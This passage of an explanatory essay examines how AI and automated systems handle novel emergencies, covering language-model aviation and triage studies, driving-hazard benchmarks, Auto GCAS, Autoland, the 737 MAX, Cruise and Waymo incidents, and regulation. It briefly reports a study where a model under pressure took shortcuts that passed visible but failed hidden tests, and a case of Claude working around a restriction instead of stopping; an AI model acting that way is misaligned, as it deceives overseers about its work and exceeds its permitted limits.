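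Yuan and colleagues tested only models, so their results do not show how models compare with pilots. *LeRAAT* (2025) describes a system that connects a language model to a flight simulator and gives it live flight data and weather, so that it can suggest, for example, where to divert after a particular failure. Professional pilots carried out an initial evaluation of the system and kept control of the decisions. Such a system would add to human judgement, and evaluating its advice would not show whether it could replace a crew.

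Fluent advice can also hide bad decisions, which a frightened crew would have little time to notice. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models as controllers in radio exchanges with pilots. Giving the models a sample transcript made eight of them sound more like real controllers but did not improve the ratings of their decisions. The researchers concluded that models should not be used for direct control for now, although they could help with training and with drafting routine messages.

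### Hazards on the road

Some driving systems use a vision-language model to plan the vehicle's path directly, so researchers can check whether the model's general knowledge leads to the right action. Manalu, Hoang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* that most earlier tests used routine traffic. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) instead adds objects to the road directly ahead of the car. Six recent models that do well on ordinary driving tests reacted weakly to them, and often barely at all.

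One of the models was then briefly trained on edited scenes in which it had to brake hard. Afterwards it reacted much better, even to objects that were not in the extra training and in fully real scenes, and its ordinary driving barely got worse. Its earlier broad training seems to have prepared it to learn an emergency response without teaching it that response. Engineers can easily foresee obstacles in the road, however, so the improvement is little evidence of how the model would handle hazards that nobody thinks to include in training.

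Models may react weakly to emergencies, where unusual details matter most, because they rely too much on what usually happens. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) found that six open-source vision-language models made confident driving decisions even when they received no image. They also responded little to changes in the weather in a scene.

A model may also describe a hazard correctly and still drive towards it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) tests for this by adding hazards to 66 real driving scenes and scoring each model's stated reasoning separately from its planned path. Text-only tests cannot detect this failure because they cover only what the model writes.

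### Medical triage

Triage means deciding which of several injured people to treat first. Experienced doctors may disagree even when they know all the facts, because some would start with the worst injuries and others with the patients they are most likely to save. DARPA's In the Moment programme therefore studies whether a machine can make the choices a trusted human decision-maker would make, rather than whether it can find a single right answer.

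*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), which DARPA funded, introduced a set of triage problems for this kind of research. In an example of the method from *DecisionFlow* (2025), a volunteer searching collapsed buildings after an earthquake finds two people who urgently need treatment. The model is given an ethical stance, such as continuing to care for existing patients, and must choose a numbered answer and justify it from that stance. DARPA's In the Moment program has also supported research on much less urgent choices, including *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025).

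A model that does well on such problems can apply priorities it is given. This could help when goals change, because an airline could state in advance how to weigh the passengers' safety against that of people on the ground. Doing well would not show that the model could recognise when those priorities no longer suited the situation. The problems also describe the injuries in words, whereas a medic has to find them and may see one patient get worse while examining another.

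### Threats and urgency

Fear makes it harder for people to think during an emergency. Language models lack the body's fear response, but their answers depend on the wording they receive, and a cockpit system might receive frightened messages from the crew. *Under Pressure* (2026) gave a very small language model the same four tasks with eight kinds of emotional wording, and ran each task five times with each wording. With calm wording, the model passed all the hidden tests of its work in one of 20 runs. It did so in eight runs with urgent wording, nine with threats and nine with approval, so the improvement did not depend on alarming language.

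The wording that the researchers labelled "pressure" had a worse effect. The model passed all the hidden tests in five of 20 runs and showed signs of taking shortcuts in 11. In three, its work passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. With so few runs for each wording and such a small model, the exact numbers mean little for the large models that might advise a pilot.

*Analysis of Threat-Based Manipulation in Large Language Models* (2025) covers 3,390 responses. Threats significantly improved 5.2 per cent of them and had negative effects in about a third of the conditions tested. Many of the supposed improvements were longer or more formal answers, which are not necessarily more correct and would waste time in an emergency.

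Finding a way round a rule is a different skill from judging when breaking it is justified, as it was when Flight 1549's captain started the auxiliary power unit early. A model that takes shortcuts under pressure may look resourceful without being able to judge this. In October 2026 Anthropic reported cases in which its model Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

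## The record of automatic systems in service

Software has made the decisions in some real emergencies involving aircraft and driverless taxis. Unlike the emergencies in experiments, these were not chosen by researchers. Aircraft systems that follow rules engineers wrote by hand have the longest record.

### Ground collision avoidance in the F-16

A fighter pilot can lose consciousness in a tight turn, or lose track of which way is up, and fly a working aircraft into the ground. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, crashes into terrain account for 75 per cent of F-16 deaths. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that two F-16 pilots died this way in the last two months of 2014, when the US Air Force had just begun installing the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent such crashes.

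The program repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the program began a standard escape manoeuvre at that moment, a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at about 5 *g*. It compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. While the path clears the ground by more than a set margin, the program does not intervene. When the clearance falls to that margin, it flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

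A rough calculation shows how late this can be. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres a second, banked so steeply that it needs a second to roll level. It loses 125 metres during the roll. The pull-up then follows an arc of radius *r*. Supporting the aircraft's weight takes about 1 *g* of the 5, which leaves 4 *g* to bend the path, so

*r* = *v*² ÷ 4*g* = 250² ÷ 39.2 ≈ 1,590 metres,

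and the height lost on the arc is *r*(1 − cos 30°), or about 210 metres. The program can therefore wait until the aircraft is some 340 metres above the ground, plus the margin, which is less than three seconds from impact.

Air Combat Command, which operates most of the US Air Force's fighters, says the system must activate only when necessary. Fighter pilots often fly low deliberately, and a system that kept interrupting them would itself be dangerous. According to Defence Blog, the pilot can override the system but does not need to activate it, so it also protects a pilot who is unconscious.

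Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots in 12 incidents. Edwards AFB reports that one was a foreign trainee who passed out from the force of a turn. These cases are much easier to interpret than NASA's estimate of how often airline pilots prevent accidents, because it is fairly clear that an unconscious pilot in a dive would have crashed.

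Auto GCAS does not have to identify why an aircraft is diving. Pulling up is the right response even if no engineer imagined the cause, as long as the aircraft handles normally and the map is accurate. A fixed rule can therefore work in some unfamiliar emergencies. But an F-16 with a bent tail might not follow the predicted path, and Lockheed Martin describes the system's purpose as preventing crashes of undamaged aircraft. The Air Force laboratory says the system can prevent 98 per cent of crashes into terrain. Those crashes account for 75 per cent of F-16 deaths, so the system would prevent about 74 per cent of all F-16 deaths (0.75 × 0.98). The remaining quarter includes deaths in accidents where pulling up does not help.

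### The first emergency use of Autoland

Garmin, a maker of aircraft electronics, introduced Autoland in 2019, mainly for small aircraft whose only pilot becomes too ill to fly. The system chooses an airport based on factors such as runway length, weather and fuel. It then broadcasts its plan by radio, lands the aircraft and stops it on the runway. Its first use in a real emergency was on 20 December 2025.

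AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) describes a flight in which two pilots were moving an otherwise empty twin-engine King Air to another airport when the cabin lost pressure. They were at 23,000 feet, where a person without extra oxygen can become confused within minutes, and Garmin's Emergency Autoland system took over automatically. Neither pilot was incapacitated. According to FLYING's *Garmin autoland passes first real world test*, they chose to leave the system on and monitor it because conditions were complex. The aircraft landed safely near Denver.

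The automated radio messages wrongly reported that the pilot was incapacitated. Two capable pilots had decided that the aircraft would be safer if they didn't fly it, a decision that AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* quotes as a "conservative judgment". The event is therefore partly an example of human judgement. The system's mistake about the crew did no harm, because a prompt landing on a suitable runway was a good plan whether or not they were conscious.

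The engines and controls were working and runways were within reach, the situation Autoland's designers had prepared for. One landing also cannot establish a failure rate, particularly with two pilots ready to step in. More than 1,700 aircraft now carry the system, according to King Air Magazine, but judging by its first six years, evidence from real emergencies will accumulate slowly.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

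In the 737 MAX, a false reading set off a dangerous automatic response. The aircraft's large engines tended to push its nose up further when it was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing therefore added a program called MCAS, which adjusted the tail to bring the nose down if a sensor measured too steep an angle. The rule was sensible, but the program relied on only one of the aircraft's two such sensors.

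On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, was reading the angle between the wing and the oncoming air about 20 degrees too high. In response, an automatic flight-control program called MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots brought it back up with switches on the control column, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered the program on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

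The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault the day before the crash, when a different crew was flying it. Without knowing the cause, that crew cut the power to the motor that moves the tail and completed the flight. The Ethiopian crew also cut the power, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail by hand, and they switched the motor back on. Human judgement made up for the bad rule on one of the three flights.

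Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and do nothing if they disagreed. The new version also acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column. Engineers could have written these additional rules before the accidents if they had asked what MCAS would do to an aircraft that was flying normally.

### The Cruise collision second by second

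Driverless taxis combine handwritten rules with parts trained on data. Cruise, a General Motors company, was running a fleet of them in San Francisco when one hit a pedestrian on the evening of 2 October 2023. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, by the engineer Philip Koopman (2024), reconstructs the accident from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The taxi had no passengers and was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. Both set off when the light turned green.

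| Seconds before (−) or after impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | A woman starts to cross the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. The taxi is moving at 5.5 mph. |
| −5.3 | She leaves the taxi's lane and enters the Nissan's. The taxi has sped up to 13.5 mph. |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way, and she stops in front of the Nissan. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking. |
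| −2.0 | The taxi's software stops tracking her reliably. |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
| −0.25 | The software orders the taxi to brake and steer. |
| 0 | The taxi hits her with its front bumper at 18.6 mph. The software records a side impact. |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops. |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again, towards the side of the road. |
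| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the movement. |
| 5.8 | The software registers the wheel slip and begins to stop the taxi. |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet. |

The taxi sped up while the woman was still in its lane because a learned part of the software predicted, correctly, that she would be gone by the time the taxi reached her. About half a second after she left the lane, the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the software did not check for collisions between other road users. A human driver who saw someone stranded in front of a moving car might have slowed down.

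Cruise later stated that its taxi "unavoidably struck" the pedestrian. The investigation's figures do not support that, because the taxi would have avoided her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. However, she was difficult to track. The software had stopped consistently classifying her as a pedestrian, and it braked because something was in the road ahead. When she was close to the taxi, the vehicle's body also hid much of her from its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The program that classified the collision relied on the positions of nearby objects just before impact, and it got the direction of the collision wrong.

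Because of this classification, the taxi pulled over instead of making an emergency stop where it was, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The rule behind this is reasonable, because a car left in a traffic lane after a minor collision can cause another one. The software is therefore designed to bring the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stop in a safer place. The usual reason for moving did not apply here, because the taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb, but an error in its estimated location kept the software from detecting this.

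The taxi stood still for only a twentieth of a second. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to it within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving again. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software never identified them as part of a person. The taxi stopped early only because the software responded to a spinning wheel. Without that sign of trouble, it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet, so the response was useful, though several seconds too late.

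This was a new kind of fault because the taxi's movement, which would normally reduce danger, endangered the trapped woman. The investigators wrote that an alert human driver would have realised there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking. But the taxi didn't need human-like judgement to avoid dragging her. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman suggests that after a crash with a pedestrian, the vehicle should wait for remote staff to confirm that it is safe before moving. This is also a fixed rule, and software can easily follow it, provided it registers that the vehicle may have hit a person.

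The crash also reflects poorly on human judgement. The Nissan's driver had the common sense that the taxi lacked, yet hit the woman without braking and then fled. The woman survived with severe injuries.

### A power cut in San Francisco

Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. On the same Saturday as the King Air's landing, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that Waymo's cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

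According to *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, though they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that the staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

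Long delays can occur when requests arrive only slightly faster than staff can answer them. Suppose the staff can answer 30 requests a minute and 40 arrive. The queue grows by ten cars a minute, so after half an hour 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait ten minutes. Relying on staff works well when one car needs help, but badly when the same event leaves a whole fleet needing it. Human drivers at a dark junction may be hesitant or reckless, but they don't all depend on the same few people for instructions.

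Some of the stopped taxis were also blocking one another. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out in an analysis that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff deal with each car separately. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and park so that it could bring the cars back in groups. Waymo later gave the software more information about regional power cuts.

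It is hard to say how often remote staff help on an ordinary day. They usually answer a question or suggest a path while the software keeps driving. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, said in 2023 that staff assisted the company's cars 2 to 4 per cent of the time in complex city driving, or roughly one to two and a half minutes an hour. Waymo's account of the power cut describes a sharp rise in requests but gives no normal rate. Without one, outsiders cannot tell how much of the fleet's good record in unusual situations depends on remote staff.

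### Floods, road closures and school buses

On 4 April 2026, an empty Waymo car got stuck in high water in San Antonio, Texas. On 20 April, another empty one drove onto a flooded road, and a creek swept it away. Crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026). Waymo then recalled 3,791 vehicles to change their software. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) quotes the federal road safety agency as saying the defect could let a car "slow and then drive into standing water".

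The slowing suggests that the software detected something unusual about the road but did not respond strongly enough. People make this mistake too, and many drown after driving into floodwater. Waymo first limited where its cars could go in bad weather while it worked on better software. This in effect narrowed the cars' operational design domain, the conditions in which a system is designed and permitted to operate.

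Waymo's cars had more difficulty with closed motorway lanes. The company recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June 2026 because some had failed to recognise closed ramps and roadworks, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. One passenger said his car sped up through a construction zone in May with police behind it. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports 11 more incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. In one, three cars drove into active roadworks. In another, a Waymo car used the hard shoulder to try to get past police who were driving across the motorway lanes to slow all traffic.

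Nobody was hurt in these incidents, but California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from the state's motorways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo also suspended motorway driving in other states and recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles. At the end of November, its only remedy was still to keep them off motorways.

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, after a crash in May at a junction where police officers were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), citing the company's filing, reports that an officer signalled the car to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then hid the officer from its sensors. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. The Cruise taxi had made a similar error when it lost track of a woman it had been following for half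 a minute. In both cases the software gave too little weight to something its sensors could no longer detect. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November.

Stopping for school buses is a still more ordinary problem. American drivers must do so when the bus's red lights are flashing. Waymo recalled about 3,000 self-driving cars in December 2025 after some had driven past stopped buses. In November 2026 the federal agency began examining whether the repair had worked, because most of the known violations had happened after Waymo installed it, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

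These were mostly familiar situations with unfamiliar details, the mildest degree of novelty, and human drivers usually deal with roadworks, police officers and school buses without having to invent anything. After such a failure, a company can correct thousands of cars within weeks, whereas each human driver has to learn separately, but the school bus case shows that a correction can also fail in thousands of cars.

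### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Despite these incidents, Waymo's cars seem to crash much less often than people do. Waymo's safety page covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in five urban areas, up to June 2026.

| Type of crash | Waymo cars, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
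| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The crash rates for human drivers come from police reports and mileage records for passenger vehicles in the same places, excluding motorways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles. Counting crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for Waymo would make human drivers look safer than they are.

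Waymo must report every injury crash to the federal government, but human drivers don't report all of theirs to the police. The company therefore assumes that 32 per cent of human injury crashes are missing from the records, and raises the human rate to 3.77 per million miles to compensate. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower.

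The result for serious injuries depends on very few crashes. Waymo calculates that human drivers would have had 55 more serious-injury crashes than its cars over the same distance, or about 58 compared with about three. Waymo's count could easily have been one or seven by chance, but even seven would be far below 58.

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars were in 68 per cent fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and in 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The difference varied widely between cities. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in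 San Francisco, but in Austin, where Waymo had driven much less, the rate was 4 per cent higher.

Critics object to comparing Waymo's driverless cars with the average human driver. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) presents the argument that this average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so beating it may mostly show that automatic emergency braking works. Insurance data partly address this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than for human drivers of the newest cars, which have modern safety equipment. Waymo collaborated on the study with the insurer Swiss Re. The human figures still include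 people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

Waymo's cars reduce injury crashes most at intersections. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles there, where human drivers would have had about 404. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 for human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that an earlier comparison also found the largest reduction at intersections. Many intersection crashes happen because somebody runs a red light or doesn't look. Software that always looks and rarely breaks the rules can prevent them without improvising, but it has less control over whether somebody hits the car from behind.

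### Waymo's model of an attentive driver

Waymo also compares its software with an imaginary driver who is never drunk, tired or distracted and is already looking at the danger as it develops. It calls this model NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict".

The model mainly estimates when such a driver would react. People react when events stop matching their expectations, so the timing depends on how quickly the evidence builds up. The danger is obvious almost at once when a car suddenly swerves across the road, but it takes longer to become clear when a car ahead slows gradually, so the simulated driver reacts later after the first sign. Waymo's researchers fitted this relationship to recordings of real traffic conflicts. Once the simulated driver has reacted, it brakes or steers as a capable person would.

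In 2022 Waymo reported a test based on reconstructions of real fatal crashes in Arizona. It replaced one of the human drivers with either a model of an attentive human driver or its own software, and calculated what would have happened. In 16 simulated crashes where another road user had started the conflict, the attentive driver model avoided ten (62.5 per cent) and Waymo's software avoided twelve (75 per cent). An attentive driver is a much harder standard than the average driver, and Waymo's advantage was much smaller, at two crashes.

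Waymo cannot use the model to calculate a crash rate for real roads, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in this ideal state. The model also covers only the few seconds in which a driver can brake or steer to avoid a collision. It could help judge whether the Cruise taxi should have braked sooner, but not what the taxi should have done after stopping with a person underneath it, when a human driver might have decided to get out and look.

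### What fleet records cannot show

An average crash rate mostly reflects ordinary dangers, so it is weak evidence of how a system handles rare emergencies. If an unfamiliar emergency came up once every 100 million miles, Waymo's fleet would have met two or three in 271 million miles. Its record of about three serious crashes would then fit cars that handled every ordinary danger perfectly but seriously hurt somebody in every unfamiliar emergency, or cars that handled every emergency well and had three ordinary crashes. Statistics for fatal crashes alone would be even less informative, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) notes that Waymo has not yet driven far enough to produce them.

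A passenger choosing a taxi could reasonably ignore the fact that a self-driving car's few failures happen in strange situations, if the car is much less likely to injure anyone overall. This argument is weaker for airliners, because airlines have already eliminated most ordinary causes of crashes. Unusual emergencies probably make up a larger share of the remaining risk, so a machine that was excellent at routine flying but weak in emergencies would bring a smaller safety benefit and a greater risk.

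Vehicles that share software can also share its defects. One driver misjudging a flood is little evidence that the next driver will, but *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (Fox Business, 2026) reported that federal regulators estimated Waymo's flood defect was present in all 3,791 recalled vehicles. The power cut was a mild example of an event that makes a whole fleet fail on the same day, and a good average over past years cannot rule out a worse one, such as a large earthquake.

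Some failures never enter the crash records. In March 2026 a Waymo car blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin. Delays like this rarely appear in the federal data, according to The Verge Today (2026), because companies have to report collisions and these delays don't involve one. The delay could still have led to a death. Koopman told Infobae that summary statistics can serve as publicity that plays down such cases. The F-16 figures have a similar gap, since a count of pilots saved leaves out the times the system acted unnecessarily or failed to act.

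Companies also control much of the information that outsiders would need. They must report crashes but not the distance their cars have driven. The insurers' researchers found that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for its competitors. Waymo publishes enough for others to check its totals, but anyone studying rare emergencies would also need data on near misses and requests for remote help, as well as the recordings from each event.

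The Cruise collision shows that what officials learn about a crash can depend on the company's willingness to explain it. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's conduct in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the day after the collision. At those meetings, staff played or tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging. In several cases, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. The law firm found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead anyone. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned about the dragging from another government agency.

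## How laws and standards define competence in an emergency

Regulators have to decide what a driverless car or pilotless aircraft must be able to do before anyone knows which emergencies it will meet. They can list the conditions in which it may operate and require a safe stop everywhere else. They can also compare it with a competent person, limit how often it may cause harm, or control how its makers develop and test it. Most rules combine these methods.

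A hypothetical emergency shows how the methods differ. A driverless taxi is carrying two passengers along a one-way street when a wildfire crosses the road ahead. The street behind them is empty, and a sensible human driver would turn round and drive back along it, even though that would be illegal.

### Permitted conditions and a safe stop

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles in the EU. The manufacturer must define the conditions the vehicle is designed to drive in (its operational design domain), which may be limited to certain roads, weather or times of day. If the vehicle reaches the edge of that domain, or a fault prevents it from driving, it must stop in the safest place it can. This is the minimal risk condition, a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". A similar Chinese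 standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules, it requires the vehicle to stop at the roadside, or in the lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe.

The taxi could meet the EU definition by stopping in the burning street, where it is unlikely to crash but its passengers may die. It could then set off again only after its own checks or a remote operator confirmed that the cause of the stop was gone. The operator could also request a short move to a better place, but at no more than 6 km/h, much slower than the fire at Mann Gulch spread.

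The same regulation could also support driving away, because it requires the vehicle to give the highest priority to protecting human life, and the safest place to stop may be outside the fire. But it also requires the vehicle to obey traffic rules, and it doesn't specify when protecting life justifies breaking one. The manufacturer would have to decide this in advance and convince the approval authority. The manufacturer also may not rank people outside the vehicle below its passengers, so the taxi could not ignore an oncoming cyclist.

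The regulation best covers situations that are only mildly new. Manufacturers should test critical situations with values beyond those in existing databases, which covers new values of known faults. If any fault weakens the brakes or steering, the vehicle must take into account what it can still do as it stops. But the vehicle has to handle only "reasonably foreseeable" critical situations, and the legal definition of the driving task excludes choosing a destination. Changing the goal is therefore largely outside the software's required task, although a remote operator may change the route if there is time.

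A safe stop works best where stopping is almost always harmless, as in a car park. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step towards allowing unlimited sales of cars that park themselves at no more than 30 km/h. Other fully automated types remain limited to 1,500 registrations a year. On ordinary streets, moving to a safe stop can cause harm, as it did when the Cruise taxi pulled over with a woman underneath it. For Flight 1549, the main difficulty would have been finding any minimal risk condition.

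### Comparison with a competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), treats this as a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. For automated lane keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition of a competent driver, as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

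This standard produces a plausible result in the wildfire, since a careful and competent driver would turn round. In English criminal law, the defence of duress of circumstances can also excuse a driver who breaks a traffic law to escape death or serious injury. But the Act requires a self-driving vehicle to be able to travel safely and legally. The first of the government's ten draft principles is to obey traffic law and the Highway Code, and the sixth includes minimising harm. The draft does not rank the two principles or make an exception for emergencies.

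The standard may also demand less improvisation than it seems to. When the government asked in an earlier consultation what would make a driver better than careful and competent, one answer was adaptability to unexpected circumstances. The government then proposed the lower standard, arguing that a higher one was undefined and would delay vehicles that could save lives. Its second draft principle requires a vehicle to stay under control during unexpected events, but a taxi can meet that requirement and still stop in front of a fire. The consultation on the draft principles closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

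In June 2026, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that a UN forum had approved the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, the rules similarly require automated driving systems to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and to comply with traffic rules.

There are two versions, for countries with different approval systems. Countries covered by the first, draft Regulation 185, have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do, according to a United Nations notice (2026). The objection period was still open at the beginning of December, so the regulation was not yet in force. The other version covers countries including the United States, but Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026)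 explains that it would not automatically change American law. Officials are still working on guidance for interpreting both versions and may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

The new rules state their duties in words, such as that the software's driving "shall not cause a collision". An older UN rule for cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways, Regulation 157, uses numbers to describe a competent driver. When another car cuts in, this model driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The car then takes 0.6 seconds to reach full deceleration, about 7.6 metres per second squared.

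The EU regulation applies similar arithmetic to the machine. The vehicle must avoid a collision with a car that cuts in if the time left before impact is at least

*v* ÷ 2β + ρ + τ ÷ 2,

where *v* is the speed at which the two are closing, β is the strongest braking, ρ is the delay before braking starts and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force. For an automated car with seated passengers, β is 6 metres per second squared, ρ is 0.1 seconds and τ is 0.3 seconds. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, it must therefore avoid any collision that is at least 1.64 seconds away. With the figures for the model driver, the same formula gives about 2.5 seconds.

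In this case, the machine has to react much faster than the person. But both calculations assume that braking is the right response, and neither would help a designer decide when a car should turn round and break the law.

### A permitted rate of harm

Aviation regulators set a numerical limit for failures of an aircraft's systems. A failure that would probably destroy the aircraft should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They derived this from the historical record, in which large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours and system failures caused about a tenth of them. They then assumed that an aircraft could have about 100 different catastrophic failures, so the limit for each was

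10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

For automated vehicles, the European Commission suggests an indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours. This limit is not directly comparable with the aviation limit, which covers one type of failure rather than all deaths.

A limit on deaths has the advantage of not penalising an illegal escape. If the taxi drives the wrong way and saves its passengers, its manufacturer is more likely to stay within the limit. But a fleet could meet it while failing in every wildfire. Suppose a taxi gets trapped once in 100 million hours of driving and both passengers always die. That adds 2 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, only a fifth of the suggested limit. The manufacturer could keep other deaths within the remaining four-fifths by preventing ordinary crashes.

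Aircraft designers may not prepare for failures they estimate to be unlikely, such as the loss of all hydraulics on Flight 232, even though these are the failures that require improvisation.

The British government considered a numerical target for self-driving vehicles, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but left it out of the draft principles. It expects that British roads will at first have too few of these vehicles to show whether they meet such a target. Crash risks also differ between types of road, and police records miss some collisions. Even with better data, the government would have collision statistics only after it had authorised the vehicles.

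### Rules for the development process

Regulators can also examine how a company builds its system. The new UN rules on automated driving rely more on this than on tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The manufacturer must run a safety management system and write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. It must also monitor its vehicles in service and report dangerous events.

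Engineers normally divide the requirements for an aircraft into requirements for each part, then check that the software meets them. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, explains in *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2026) that such requirements may not fully describe how a system that learned from data will behave. It therefore wants evidence about the data and training as well as the finished system. Developers would have to show, for example, that their data represent the intended operations and that their tests cover abnormal conditions.

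EASA classifies AI systems by how much people are involved. At Level 1, the system assists a person. At Level 2, it can decide and act under human oversight. At Level 3, it may operate with little or no human intervention, as a pilotless airliner would.

EASA's first proposed rules, published in November 2025, cover only Levels 1 and 2. They also leave reinforcement learning for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. The proposal would therefore not cover many of the learned controllers that flew damaged aircraft in experiments, because they used reinforcement learning. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency had not yet published its responses to public comments, and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to particular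 parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft concept paper that extends its guidance to reinforcement learning and Level 3, and comments on it closed in August.

The US FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue to learn. It recommends introducing AI gradually, beginning with uses where a failure would do less harm. It also advises against treating AI as if it were a person, which fits poorly with defining competence by comparison with a careful human driver. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE have worked on a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing machine learning for aircraft. It focuses on models whose training ends before they enter service, so it does not cover controllers that keep learning after an aircraft is damaged.

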